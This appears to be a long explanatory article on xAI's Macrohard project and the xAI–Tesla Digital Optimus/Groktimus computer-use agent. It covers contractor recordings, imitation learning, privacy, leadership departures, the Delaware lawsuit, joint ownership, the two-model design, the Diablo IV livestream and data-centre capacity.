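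xAI advertised for a *MACROHARD Tutor* to supply data and annotations, test computer-use agents and look for "subtle bugs, failure modes, and unexpected agent behaviors". The tasks ranged from spreadsheets and slide editors to video games. Applicants had to be comfortable recording audio, video, screen sessions and interaction logs (records of what a user clicks and types). The job paid $15 to $40 an hour. xAI didn't say whether tutors were among the 600 contractors, though the work sounds very similar.

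The advert required exceptional computer literacy and good English but no professional qualification, and it listed a technical background only as an advantage. People hired on those terms could teach an agent to format a spreadsheet or book a meeting, but few could show it how to design a rocket engine or plan a patient's treatment. xAI would have needed another source for the expert half of Pohlen's definition.

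The usual way to train an agent on such recordings is imitation. A recording of the $90 refund, for example, contains 12 actions, and each becomes a training example that pairs the task and the screen with what the person did next. The model gives a probability to each possible next action. If it gives 20% to the button the contractor clicked and 50% to the one beside it, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the contractor's button more likely. Training minimises the sum of −log *p*(action | task, screens so far) over all the recorded actions, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Language models learn to predict the next word by the same method.

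With enough recordings, the model can learn what refund forms in many programs have in common, which may explain its successes on tasks it hasn't seen. Contractors can make the recordings more useful by writing down the goal, marking mistaken clicks so that the model doesn't copy them, and noting whether the final result was correct.

Learning by imitation makes the build-up of errors worse. Competent people rarely open the wrong customer's account, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from this mistake. An agent that makes it is in an unfamiliar situation, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too. Testers can find these situations and show the agent how to recover. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, letting the agent practise on copies of real programs and rewarding it for finishing the task, but this requires a reliable way to check that it has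 finished. How xAI combined these methods isn't public.

Recordings also show what people did but not why. A bookkeeper might reject an invoice because she remembers a phone call with the supplier, and the screen would show only the rejection. xAI may have wanted audio so that contractors could explain their decisions as they worked. Even so, the recordings might miss the knowledge that people find hardest to put into words.

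### Consent and privacy

xAI listed recording among the requirements for the tutor job, so applicants knew about it, but much less is known about what they agreed to. Another version of the advert allowed for tutors who worked on their own computers, where a recording could easily pick up passwords, private messages, or emails from friends, clients or other employers, who hadn't agreed to anything. xAI didn't explain in either version how long it would keep recordings or how it would remove other people's information.

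xAI had already met resistance from its own staff over similar requests. In an earlier project to teach Grok about faces, it asked employees to film conversations of 15 to 30 minutes. More than 200 took part, according to *xAI workers balked over training request to help “give Grok a face”*. xAI promised to use the videos only for training, but others refused to sign the consent form because they were uneasy about giving it "perpetual" access to their data. People Matters reported that xAI also told the tutors who trained Grok to install Hubstaff, a program that tracks screen activity, on their personal laptops if they had no company machine. At least one reportedly resigned. Hubstaff was for monitoring staff rather than training agents, and neither case reveals the terms for Macrohard's contractors.

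Other companies collect the same sort of data. In April 2026 Meta began recording its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and taking occasional screenshots, to train agents. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, looked forward to agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. Unlike xAI's tutors, who had applied for a job that involved being recorded, Meta's employees were recorded doing their ordinary jobs.

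By August, Musk had told SpaceX's employees that he also planned to train Grok on the company's internal data and their contributions. "So in a way, it will be trained on you," he said, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX had not fully explained what information it would include or how it would handle employees' data.

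## How the division was set up, stalled and passed to Tesla

Musk gave Macrohard its own division on 11 February 2026, nine days after SpaceX bought xAI. At a staff meeting, he split xAI into four areas: Grok, coding, Imagine and Macrohard. He posted a recording of the meeting on X. Babu and Hu reported that Aman Madaan would lead Grok's main model and voice features, Manuel Kroiss would lead coding models and machine-learning infrastructure, Guodong Zhang would lead Imagine, which generates pictures and video, and Toby Pohlen would lead Macrohard. All of them except Madaan were co-founders of xAI.

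Macrohard's agents were supposed to run a software company, but under this split the models that would write the software belonged to Kroiss's division. Executives told the meeting that coding was a priority. Press accounts differed on what Macrohard covered. Fortune (2026) described it that week as a coding and agents project competing with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both of which are mainly programming tools. Dataconomy described a much wider range, from simple computer simulations to modelling whole corporations.

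Musk's main reason for the change was speed. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He wrote on X that a company's structure "must evolve just like any living organism", and that the reorganisation had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people".

Two of xAI's co-founders had announced their departures earlier that week. Tony Wu went first, and Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety teams, followed on Tuesday, the day before the meeting (Oreskovic, 2026). Fortune also mentioned reported tensions inside xAI over technical demands and the pace of product development. The public statements don't show whether Musk was repairing the company after people left or people left because they knew what he was planning.

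### Pohlen's 16 days

Macrohard had already gone through several leaders by then. Business Insider's March investigation, the most detailed of the project, found that two of them had left xAI in February. The extracts in Briefly's *XAI's Macrohard project stalls as Tesla ramps up a similar AI agent* don't include their names. Pohlen was therefore at least the third person to lead the work in about six months.

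He was an engineer who had been with xAI since its founding in 2023 and had designed its logo, according to the Memphis Flyer. On the evening of Thursday 26 February, he announced on X that it had been his last day. He had been in charge for 16 days, counting both the day of the staff meeting and the day of the post.

In his farewell, Pohlen wrote, "Three years, thousands of PRs [proposed code changes], and a million jokes." He thanked Musk for what he had learnt about "execution, speed, and product perfectionism". He had no new job to announce and planned to sleep for more than eight hours a night, write down what he had learnt and then think about what to do next (Business Today, 2026). Musk replied with appreciation (Sen, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI Loses Half Its Founders As Toby Pohlen Steps Down*).

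These exchanges are poor evidence of why he left. Founders usually own shares in their company, and SpaceX was preparing to go public, so everyone involved had a reason to stay polite. The Memphis Flyer noted that the technology press saw the series of departures as part of those preparations.

Pohlen also could not have caused most of the division's problems in sixteen days, though he might have discovered them in that time. The turnover of leaders began before he took over, and the trouble with scaling up that insiders described to Business Insider probably did too.

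### What Business Insider found

Business Insider reported on 11 March, four weeks after the staff meeting, that nearly two dozen xAI engineers had identified themselves on X or LinkedIn as working on Macrohard. Most had since left the company or moved to another team, and more than a dozen had departed in the previous month.

A count based on public profiles will miss people who don't list their employer, and an engineer who moves to another team may still do useful work for xAI. Even so, a loss of this size would severely disrupt most software projects. The departing engineers would have known which training methods had failed and why the harness worked the way it did, and a replacement could need months to learn this.

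xAI showed few signs of rebuilding the team. It had paused the project in which contractors recorded their computer use, which cut off a source of new training examples. Parameter reported that xAI's careers page listed no openings that Wednesday morning, and Molla described what appeared to be a hiring freeze. The empty page is fairly weak evidence, because companies also recruit privately and Musk was looking for new staff within days.

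Some of Macrohard's work and computers had reportedly gone to Tesla's Autopilot team, which develops the driving software for its cars. An AI company can pause recruitment for a month and lose little, but a team can't train new models without computers. The transfer is therefore a stronger sign that xAI didn't expect its own team to restart soon.

A shortage of money doesn't explain the stall. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, records an operating loss of $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million for the AI segment, which includes xAI's business, in the first three months of 2026. But the segment also spent $7.7 billion on buildings, equipment and other capital items in those months. The pay of two dozen engineers and 600 contractors would have been a small expense by comparison.

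### Musk's announcement of a joint project

Hours after the report appeared, Musk posted that "Macrohard or Digital Optimus" was a joint project between xAI and Tesla, in which Grok would direct a faster agent built by Tesla. He said the project was part of Tesla's investment agreement with xAI and that "no other company can yet do this".

Business Insider reported that xAI's project had faltered while Tesla accelerated a similar one of its own. Musk's post described a single project with two names, which implied that the work had never stopped. Both accounts could be partly right, because a joint project could continue at Tesla after most of the people working on it at xAI had left. However, Macrohard no longer had the team of engineers that had built its first version.

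Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, became responsible for restarting xAI's project. This was a practical choice, since the Autopilot team already had some of Macrohard's computers and knew how to build fast models that respond to live video.

That same week Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it completely, as had happened at Tesla. He apologised to talented people whom xAI had turned down for jobs or interviews, and said he and a colleague were going back through the rejected applications. xAI also hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, which SpaceX later bought.

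By 16 March 2026, nine of the 11 co-founders other than Musk had left since 2024, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*. The two still there were Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, according to AI Productivity's *xAI Loses 7 of 11 Co-Founders as Macrohard Coding Project Stalls*. Zhang, the head of Imagine, was among the last to leave. Two of the four people Musk had put in charge on 11 February had therefore left within five weeks.

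### Planned reorganisation or failure

Musk says he meant most of this to happen. AI Productivity reports that he described the departures as "push, not pull", meaning he had forced people out. At the February meeting, he said some employees suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones, according to a New York Times report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites.

Several facts support Musk. He said publicly in February that he was parting with people, before most of the Macrohard departures were known. Dismissing them as a group would explain why so many left within a few weeks. Moving computers to Tesla, instead of giving them to Grok or Imagine, also suggests that he still wanted the agents. There was also a good case for combining the projects, since otherwise two of his teams would have been building the same kind of agent with different methods.

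The date of Pohlen's appointment counts against this explanation. An executive who planned to move Macrohard to Tesla in March would have had little reason to make it one of xAI's four divisions and give it a new head in February. Musk's warm reply to Pohlen also seems inconsistent with having pushed him out, although Musk may simply have been polite. If the plan was to keep the project going through the change, xAI's decision to pause the recordings is odd, because a team at Tesla could have used them too.

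Musk's phrase "not built right" doesn't sound like a description of a plan that worked, either. He was talking about the whole of xAI, and he could sincerely believe both that he built it badly and that he is now fixing it on purpose. But he conceded that something had gone wrong before the fixing began.

Quiroz-Gutierrez blames the loss of talent for the stall. This is plausible, but engineers may also have left because the project was already in trouble. Briefly's summary mentions that Musk had criticised its progress, which could have prompted departures. The insiders' complaints about scaling up also seem to support this explanation, as does Tesla's choice of a different technical approach, which the next section describes.

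Most likely, Musk did plan to reorganise xAI and remove some of its staff, but the Macrohard division failed anyway, and sometime between 11 February and 11 March he changed his mind about where the work should happen. The team failed, and possibly its method did too. This is much weaker evidence of whether agents can run a software company, because the division broke up before anyone outside xAI could test what it had made.

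### Tesla's $2 billion and the Delaware lawsuit

Moving the work from xAI to Tesla created a legal and financial problem, because Musk runs both companies but they have different owners.

Tesla had already invested about $2 billion in xAI, as it disclosed with its financial results on 28 January 2026. The investment was part of a funding round that valued xAI at $230 billion. Executives argued that it would save Tesla money because the company could spend less on its own AI, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said that xAI would eventually help manage Tesla's fleets of self-driving cars and Optimus robots.

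At that valuation, Tesla's $2 billion bought less than 1% of xAI. When SpaceX acquired xAI a few days later, Tesla's stake became 18,990,195 SpaceX shares. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June for $135 each, which made Tesla's stake worth about $2.56 billion, a paper gain of more than a quarter in under five months. That gain doesn't measure whether Tesla gets a fair return on the engineers and technology it puts into Macrohard.

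Some Tesla shareholders had been objecting to xAI for much longer. The Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund sued Musk in the Delaware Court of Chancery in June 2024, accusing him of breaching his fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of a company's leaders to put its interests ahead of their own. According to Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that he diverted AI staff, shipments of Nvidia chips and strategic attention from Tesla to xAI for his own benefit. They want the court to make him hand his xAI stake to Tesla.

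Musk had argued that Tesla and xAI did different things. In September 2024, after a report that Tesla might share revenue with xAI in return for using its models, he wrote that Tesla had "no need to license anything from xAI". He said xAI's models were too large to run on the computers in Tesla's cars. Electrek argues that the joint project invalidates this defence, because Grok now directs Tesla's agent. It also notes that in January 2026 xAI executives told investors they wanted to develop AI to power robots like Optimus.

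Electrek's conclusion goes too far. The new design fits Musk's technical point from 2024, since Grok stays on Nvidia-based servers and only Tesla's smaller model runs on the car chip. A decision to cooperate in 2026 also doesn't prove that xAI's business belonged inside Tesla when Musk founded xAI in 2023. But the claim of "no need" is now very hard to defend, because Tesla has put $2 billion into xAI and is building a product that requires xAI's model. The plaintiffs can reasonably ask why Tesla didn't develop that model itself.

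The claims about staff and chips may matter more because they concern resources Tesla already had. If Musk sent xAI processors that Tesla had ordered and needed, Tesla suffered a loss even if the companies later became partners.

The case was still unresolved when Musk announced the joint project in March 2026. SpaceX's purchase of xAI has since complicated the remedy, because Musk's xAI shares became SpaceX shares. A court that ruled against him would have to decide how much of his much larger SpaceX holding came from xAI.

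SpaceX's investors could make the opposite complaint about the transfer of Macrohard's computers. SpaceX owned xAI by then, and xAI gave Tesla's engineers some of its work and equipment. If Tesla paid too little for what it received, SpaceX's shareholders bore the cost.

### Who owns the joint work

In May 2026 SpaceX and Tesla had not yet decided who would own Macrohard. SpaceX told investors in its S-1, first published on 20 May, that the project was in "the very early stages" and that the two companies still had to settle details including "financial terms, intellectual property rights, and the ultimate term of our collaboration". Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) quotes the passage, which is about conflicts of interest.

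This is hard to reconcile with the impression Musk gave in March, when he called the project part of an investment agreement. The agreement may have committed the companies to work together without dividing the results. In that case, Tesla would have paid its $2 billion before knowing what share of the project it would own. The phrase "very early stages" also suggests less progress than Musk had implied nine months earlier, when he called the project "very real."

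SpaceX was more ambitious elsewhere in the document. The June amendment defines Macrohard as a platform "we are currently developing", designed among other things to "create a fully AI-operated software company". SpaceX says it is developing the platform with Tesla and believes it could "fundamentally transform how companies are structured and operate". But it also refers to "augmenting human operation of computers" and lists "digital human augmentation" among its growth plans, a description that would also fit an agent that helps an accountant work faster without replacing anyone.

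The missing terms could be worth far more than Tesla's stake. If the joint product earned a $1 billion profit and the companies shared it equally, Tesla would receive $500 million. If SpaceX owned the product and paid Tesla only for chips, Tesla would earn its margin on the chips and have an indirect claim on about $1.4 million of the profit through its roughly 0.14% stake in SpaceX. Tesla's shareholders therefore can't rely on the investment to compensate them for a bad agreement.

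Ownership would matter even more if the partnership ended. SpaceX would presumably keep Grok, and Tesla would keep its driving software, but the model that operates the computer draws on work from both companies. Both may also have a stake in the recordings that xAI's contractors made, if Tesla has used them for training. Without a contract, either company could claim the combined agent, and each might need the other's permission to sell it.

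Musk's companies already trade with each other on a large scale. Electrek reports that in 2025 xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla, mostly Megapack batteries for its data centres, and SpaceX bought another $144 million. Tesla also sells Megapacks to other customers, so the fairness of those sales is easier to check than that of a deal for half of an unfinished agent, for which there are no comparable sales.

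SpaceX has some protection against a one-sided deal. It said that on going public it would adopt a policy requiring its board's audit committee to review transactions over $120,000 in which a director, senior executive or large shareholder has a material interest. A committee member with such an interest can't take part in the decision. But the policy pre-approves certain transactions, and Musk's special shares give him about 82% of the votes, enough to control the election of the whole board.

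Ordinary SpaceX shareholders have few ways to intervene. To put most proposals to a vote, an investor or group must hold at least 3% of the voting shares, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price. SpaceX's bylaws send most internal disputes to a Texas business court or to arbitration and rule out class actions. According to Electrek, SpaceX has given up its claim to certain business opportunities that come to Musk, so he has no duty to offer them to SpaceX first. A suit like the one in Delaware would be much harder to bring against him at SpaceX.

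### Talk of a merger

A merger of SpaceX and Tesla would settle the ownership of Macrohard, because one company would own all of it. Semafor reported that the first version of SpaceX's S-1 set off speculation that the company would buy Tesla soon after going public. In the amended version, SpaceX added that it "may issue a significant amount of equity in connection with future transactions". Fortune (2026) reported that some Wall Street observers thought this too strong to be routine legal language and saw it as making a purchase of Tesla more likely.

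The sentence is weak evidence for such a large deal. Companies often warn new shareholders that they may pay for acquisitions with stock, and the same document mentions an arrangement with Cursor, so SpaceX had at least one other possible purchase in mind.

In December the merger was still speculation, which the Groktimus showing had revived. According to 함, the AI groups behind the showing used the matching names SpaceX Super Intelligence and Tesla Super Intelligence on X. Closer cooperation makes a merger more convenient, but it can also make one less necessary if the companies agree on terms.

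Buying Tesla would also bring back the conflict of interest on a much larger scale. Someone would have to set the number of SpaceX shares given for each Tesla share, and every extra share for Tesla's owners would dilute the stakes of SpaceX's existing owners. Musk could win a vote at SpaceX by himself. Tesla's other shareholders would have to decide whether the price made up for what they believe he had already taken from them, including the xAI stake that the Delaware plaintiffs want back.

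## Digital Optimus and Groktimus, the two-model design that followed

Tesla's engineers replaced the screenshot loop with live video and divided the agent's work between two models. In the design Musk described on 11 March 2026, a small, fast model from Tesla processes the video of the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. Grok, which is larger and slower, sets the goals and plans how to reach them.

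eWeek gives part of the reason for the change. It reports that xAI paused its contractors' recordings after researchers found flaws in the model and decided to revise their approach. Which flaws they found isn't public. But an agent that checks the screen only every few seconds has some obvious ones, and live video addresses those directly.

The fast model takes the last five seconds of screen video and turns them directly into mouse movements, clicks and key presses, according to 量子位's *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (2026), a Chinese report on the December livestream. LexisNexis describes the model as processing keyboard and mouse actions as well as video, which may mean that it also receives a record of its own recent actions. It would need that record to tell whether a window had opened because of its own click or for some other reason.

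Musk compared Grok's part to navigation software that guides an agent through a piece of work. The comparison explains the division of labour well, since Grok chooses the steps and the agent carries them out, much as a satnav chooses the turns and the driver steers. But a satnav starts with a map of the roads, and there is no equivalent map of how a particular firm corrects its invoices, so Grok would often have to work out the steps as it went along.

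### The arithmetic of delay

The frame rate of the fast model's video input isn't public. At an assumed 30 frames a second, five seconds of video contains 150 frames. An agent that needs three seconds for each step receives one frame in every 90, or one or two in the same five seconds.

The other 89 frames can show brief events that the screenshots miss. A "Refund sent" message that stays up for two seconds fills 60 frames of video, but about one time in three it will appear and disappear between two screenshots. If a warning flashes for half a second, the screenshots will miss it five times in six.

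An agent that receives 30 frames a second can still take longer than a thirtieth of a second to react. If capturing a frame takes 15 milliseconds, running the model takes 30 and clicking takes another 15, the agent acts on an image that is 60 milliseconds, or about two frames, old. A person, who takes about 250 milliseconds to react, is seven to eight frames behind, and the screenshot agent is 90 frames behind.

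The model has to be small because it must process a new frame every 33 milliseconds to keep up with the video. If each frame at full detail contains 1,000 image patches, the five-second window holds 150,000. Engineers can reduce the work by reusing results from earlier frames, ignoring unchanged parts of the screen or shrinking the picture. Shrinking does little harm in a game, where a monster is still recognizable at half size, but in a spreadsheet it could make an 8 look like a 3.

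### System 1 and System 2

*马斯克：特斯拉AI在AI4芯片上可以打到暗黑破坏神折磨II了* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) describes Tesla's model as "System 1" and Grok as "System 2", terms popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is quick, automatic thinking, such as recognising an angry face, and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking, such as multiplying 23 by 47 in your head.

The comparison captures the difference in speed but is misleading in other ways. In people, the two systems are labels for kinds of thinking in one brain that draw on the same memories. Digital Optimus has two separate models, one designed for a Tesla chip and the other for Nvidia-based servers that may be far away. Each can use only the information it collects itself or receives from the other.

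People also turn slow thinking into habit. A new bookkeeper thinks about every step of issuing a refund in her first week, but about hardly any by her tenth. Grok might work out how to handle an unfamiliar form, but models of this kind generally don't learn while they work, so the fast model would need Grok's help with the same form the next day unless engineers retrained it.

A person's quick reactions include a sense that something is wrong, which makes them stop and think. Tesla's model needs an equivalent signal because it is the model that processes the screen when something unexpected appears.

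### Correcting an invoice

Suppose the accounting-software firm has billed a bakery for 12 users at $100 each, but the bakery has only 10, and somebody asks the agent to correct the invoice. Musk's description doesn't specify how the two models would share this job, so the sequence and times below are invented, with four seconds allowed for each of Grok's decisions.

| Time | On the screen | Tesla's fast model | Grok |
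|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 s | The request | Waits | Works out that the total should fall from $1,200 to $1,000 and sends an instruction to change 12 users to 10 |
| 4–12 s | The billing program | Finds the invoice, opens it and replaces 12 with 10 | Waits |
| 12 s | A dialog box opens over the Save button, warning that a colleague has changed the invoice and offering "Reload" or "Overwrite" | Stops the pointer and asks Grok | Receives the question |
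| 12–16 s | The dialog box | Keeps still | Chooses "Reload", because overwriting would erase the colleague's change |
| 16–22 s | The invoice, now with a $50 discount | Enters 10 again and saves | Waits |
| 22–24 s | "Invoice saved", which then disappears | Reports that the save worked | Receives the report |
| 24–28 s | A total of $950 | Waits | Traces the missing $50 to the discount and accepts the total |

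A screenshot agent might have clicked where the Save button had been, hit "Overwrite" by accident and billed the bakery $50 too much. Live video makes that accident much less likely, but the fast model could still select "Overwrite" deliberately. People dismiss many dialog boxes without reading them, and a model trained on recordings of people could learn to do the same. It would then make the mistake in a fraction of a second, long before Grok could intervene.

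Referring every decision to Grok as a precaution would lose most of the fast model's speed advantage. If a job contains 100 small decisions and Grok takes four seconds over each, the agent spends almost seven minutes waiting. If the fast model refers only five of them, the agent waits 20 seconds. Much of the design's benefit therefore depends on the fast model selecting the right five, even though it has less knowledge than Grok.

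The five-second window causes trouble here too. "Invoice saved" disappears from the screen at 24 seconds and from the fast model's video at 29. If the fast model hasn't passed the message on by then, the agent has to reopen the invoice to check whether the save worked.

### What the design takes from Tesla's cars

Elluswamy wrote on X that Groktimus controls a computer "end to end" using the same technology as Tesla's driving software and the Optimus robot, according to 量子位. Like the driving software, it takes in live video and produces actions, in this case with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would.

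"End to end" refers to how engineers train such a system. They could build driving software in stages, with one part to find pedestrians, another to predict where they will walk and a third to steer around them. In an end-to-end system, a network learns the whole path from camera video to steering and braking, and training adjusts all of it according to the final action. Nobody has to write a rule for recognising a pedestrian or, on a computer, a Save button. Mistakes are harder to explain, however. A system built in stages might record that it failed to detect a dialog box, whereas an end-to-end network may leave only the wrong click as evidence.

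量子位 argues that spotting a monster charging across a chaotic game screen is essentially the same problem as spotting a pedestrian crossing the road. The comparison is fair for games, but Elluswamy was describing shared technology, and driving footage can't teach a model what an invoice is. The model still needs recordings of computer work or practice at it. Tesla can gather driving video from cars on the road, but it has no comparable source of office recordings.

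Office work also gives much slower feedback than driving. When a car drifts out of its lane, the error is visible within a second or so. If an agent bills the bakery for the wrong number of users, the bakery might not complain for six weeks. The agent may have made thousands of other clicks by then, and engineers who want to train it on the mistake first have to find the click that caused it.

A driver can usually decide what to do from the road in view, the route and the last few seconds, but someone preparing monthly accounts may need an email from Monday and a decision the company made last year. An hour of office work contains 720 five-second windows, and any information needed for longer than one window has to be stored in Grok's memory or some other record.

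Small errors also matter less in driving. Nobody notices if a car is ten centimetres to the left of its ideal position, but one incorrect digit makes a bank account number wrong. A British account number in its international form has 22 characters, so a model that typed each one correctly 99.9% of the time would get the whole number wrong about once in 46 attempts. Built-in check digits would catch most of those errors, and the agent could avoid many by copying and pasting. But amounts of money have no check digits, so they wouldn't reveal that the agent had typed $10,000 instead of $1,000.

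### Diablo in October and November

Musk's public reports of progress have mostly been about games. On 13 October 2026, he said that Digital Optimus could get about halfway through Diablo's campaign just by watching the screen. He also said it was good at the shooter Counter-Strike and was learning League of Legends, with the aim of playing any game. BriefTea's *Tesla's Optimus AI plays Counter-Strike and Diablo by watching, says Musk* notes that he shared no video or scores. It also mentions a Tesla job advert for work on agents that browse the web and use professional programs, so the company's plans went beyond games.

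In Diablo, the player controls a hero, seen from above, who fights crowds of monsters and collects better equipment from them. The latest version, Diablo IV, comes from Blizzard, which Microsoft has owned since 2023. The game suits a test of live control because monsters attack from several directions at once and don't wait for the player to decide. The player also makes slower decisions, such as which skills to develop and which armour to keep. In principle, the fast model could control the hero in fights while Grok made these slower decisions.

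On 20 November, Musk posted that Tesla's AI, running on the small AI4 computer, could now reach the Torment II difficulty level. 瓦砾村夫 explains that the Torment levels come late in the game, when monsters have far more health and do far more damage, while the hero's armour and resistances weaken. To progress steadily, a player needs good equipment and a sensible combination of skills as well as quick reactions.

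The two statements describe different tasks, so they don't establish a big advance in under six weeks. The campaign requires a player to follow a long series of instructions through new places, while the later game involves a lot of repeated fighting. A player can reach Torment with a new hero without replaying the campaign, so Musk's second claim doesn't imply that the model finished the story. He also didn't say how many attempts the model made or who chose the equipment. If people chose it, they did much of the work that the design assigns to Grok.

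### The livestream of 1 December

On 29 November, before the public showing, Musk said he would try an early test version of Groktimus with a druid, a hero type in Diablo, with skills built around an attack called Trample. He warned that the stream might be embarrassing.

The X account of SpaceX Super Intelligence broadcast the game on 1 December, the first day of Diablo IV's Tyrael's Gambit season. The stream lasted three hours, according to *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer* (Imperatrice, 2026). A level-41 hero named Groktimus played on Hard difficulty in a team with three human players. 量子位 describes it moving around the battlefield, using its abilities, completing the "Glints of Hope" objective and returning to town for the reward.

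Hard is much easier than Torment II. Players start a new hero for each season and have to build it up before they can attempt the hardest levels, so the lower setting doesn't contradict Musk's November post. But the public has seen the model play only on Hard, and Musk's word is the only evidence for its play on Torment II.

The teammates also make its performance hard to judge. In a group of four, stronger players can kill most of the monsters and lead the way to the objective, so a weak player can finish the quest by following them and attacking whatever is nearest. A solo run would have been more informative, as would figures for how much damage each player did and how often each hero died.

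The speed impressed people most. A technology commentator known as Chubby pointed out that anyone who has played Diablo IV knows how quickly a good player must react. 量子位 contrasted the stream with a recent showing of an AI playing Honkai: Star Rail, a turn-based game that gives a model plenty of time to think. It argued that an agent using the screenshot loop would die in Diablo before its model had finished processing the screenshot.

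Z0RN (2026) reports that, in *Diablo IV*, Groktimus works only from the pixels on the screen, with no direct access to the game's API, memory or internal system data. If so, it has the same information as a human player. This matters because a program that read the game's memory could get the exact position and health of every monster without having to recognise anything, and few office programs would give an agent that kind of access.

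### Doubts about scripts and human help

The stream included a panel that lit up as the agent used the controls. At one moment in a fight, it showed the R key, the right mouse button and a pointer position of (959, 317). Some viewers objected that the panel proved only that some input was reaching the game. The same clicks could have come from an ordinary background script or from a person who had taken over.

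They are right about the panel, which can't identify the player because it would look the same whoever or whatever was at the controls. Some Korean viewers went further and said that a person seemed to have stepped in briefly partway through the stream. They were judging from the video, and a sudden change in how the hero moved could also have come from a new instruction from Grok. 量子位 suggests that any intervention would perhaps bear out Musk's warning about embarrassment. Stepping in briefly to help a stuck model would also be much less significant than a person playing throughout.

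Gamers already had reasons to distrust Musk. In January 2025, some accused him of hiring better players to play for him, and Diablo IV was one of the games he boasted about (Rogelberg, 2025, *Gamers are accusing Elon Musk of cheating at popular video games*). Fortune (2025) described an online audience jeering him that April, still angry that he had lied about being among the world's best players of two games. This history is evidence about Musk's reliability when he talks about games, but not about what Tesla's engineers built.

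The claim is plausible. Tesla has years of experience with fast models that respond to video, and playing on Hard with three teammates is not so difficult that the companies would need to fake it. That the model did most of the playing is easier to believe than that it did all of it without help.

An outsider could test for a script by covering part of the screen, such as the hero's health, without changing the game. A model that relied on pixels should then play worse, while a script that read the game's memory would be unaffected. Ruling out human help would be harder, because covering the screen would affect a person too. The companies would have to let someone independent inspect the computer and compare the model's recorded outputs with the clicks that reached the game. By 5 December, no such test had been reported, nor had any reply from SpaceX or Tesla to the doubts.

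### From Diablo to office work

Imperatrice argues that the demonstration was less trivial than it looked, because reacting in real time to a changing screen is one of the hardest problems for AI agents. This is right if Groktimus played without help. A three-hour game at 30 frames a second contains 324,000 frames, and the agent had to keep choosing actions throughout. The same ability would let an office agent stop when a dialog box appeared or read a message before it disappeared.

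Most office programs, though, don't require quick reactions. The hard part of preparing an invoice is often deciding what it should contain. Speed, the fast model's main strength, therefore matters less in accounting than in Diablo, and Grok's planning matters more. Viewers of the stream could see the clicking but had no good way to tell how much planning Grok did or whether it made any difference.

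Mistakes in Diablo also do little harm. A hero who dies can try again, and a click that lands slightly to one side of a monster may still hit it, whereas a wrong payment is harder to undo. The game gives frequent signs of success, including damage numbers, rewards and completed objectives, which an agent can use to practise millions of times. A company's accounts don't provide a similar signal each time a bookkeeper makes a sound decision.

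Skill at a game doesn't automatically carry over to other work. In 2019, OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 beat the reigning world champions, which is far more than Groktimus has shown, but it could do nothing else. OpenAI's system received its information through an API, so Groktimus has a more general way of operating a computer. But the stream showed that method in only one game. It didn't test whether the model could open a program it had never practised with, copy figures accurately between two documents or remember a customer's request hours later.

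The history of Tesla's driving software is also a reason to be cautious about dates. Fully autonomous cars have taken far longer than Musk forecast, as eWeek pointed out when he announced the joint project. An office agent that works well for three hours may still need somebody to check its invoices, just as a car that drives well for three hours can still need a person ready to take the wheel. For a product meant to replace staff, the cost of that checking could matter more than how fast the agent works.

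A more useful demonstration would give Groktimus a few hundred mixed tasks in ordinary office programs, including some it had never practised, and report how many it finished correctly without help. News coverage up to 5 December did not mention an office-work demonstration, a date for a public beta or a release. According to 量子位, Musk expects a physical Optimus robot to sit down at a computer in 2027 and play games itself.

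## Where the agents would run and what they would cost

Of the two models in Digital Optimus, Grok has to run in a data centre because it is too large for Tesla's AI4 chip. Grok V9-Medium, a version from June 2026, has 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to Tech Times' *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (2026). At one byte each, they would fill 1,500 gigabytes of memory, and an AI4 has 16. Tesla's fast model could run on an AI4 in a parked car or in a box at a charging station.

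Ghori said in January 2026 that xAI eventually wanted to run up to a million human emulators at once, eWeek reported. A million would be more than four times Microsoft's workforce.

### Colossus 2

Grok's half of the work would run in Nvidia-based data centres such as Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres partly through satellite images, estimates in *Colossus 2* (2026) that the site has 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Its chips have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a unit of measurement. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $35.8 billion. The site's capacity doubled between April and June 2026, and a third building should bring it to 1,531 megawatts in early 2027.

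In November, Colossus 2 was the world's second-largest AI data center by power capacity, behind a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About 80% of the power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

xAI painted "MACROHARD" on the roof of one of its data centres, as Molla noted. The paint is no guide to what the computers do. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Cursor and with Anthropic, which makes competing agents. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of the older Colossus 1. Any capacity that SpaceX gives to a million emulators is capacity it can't offer to these users.

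### AI4 units at charging stations

On 12 March 2026, the day after he announced the joint project, Musk wrote about putting millions of dedicated Digital Optimus units at Superchargers, Tesla's fast-charging stations. He said the stations had about seven gigawatts of available power. Asianet Newsable reported that Tesla was already deploying the units, but in July Musk was still describing a design.

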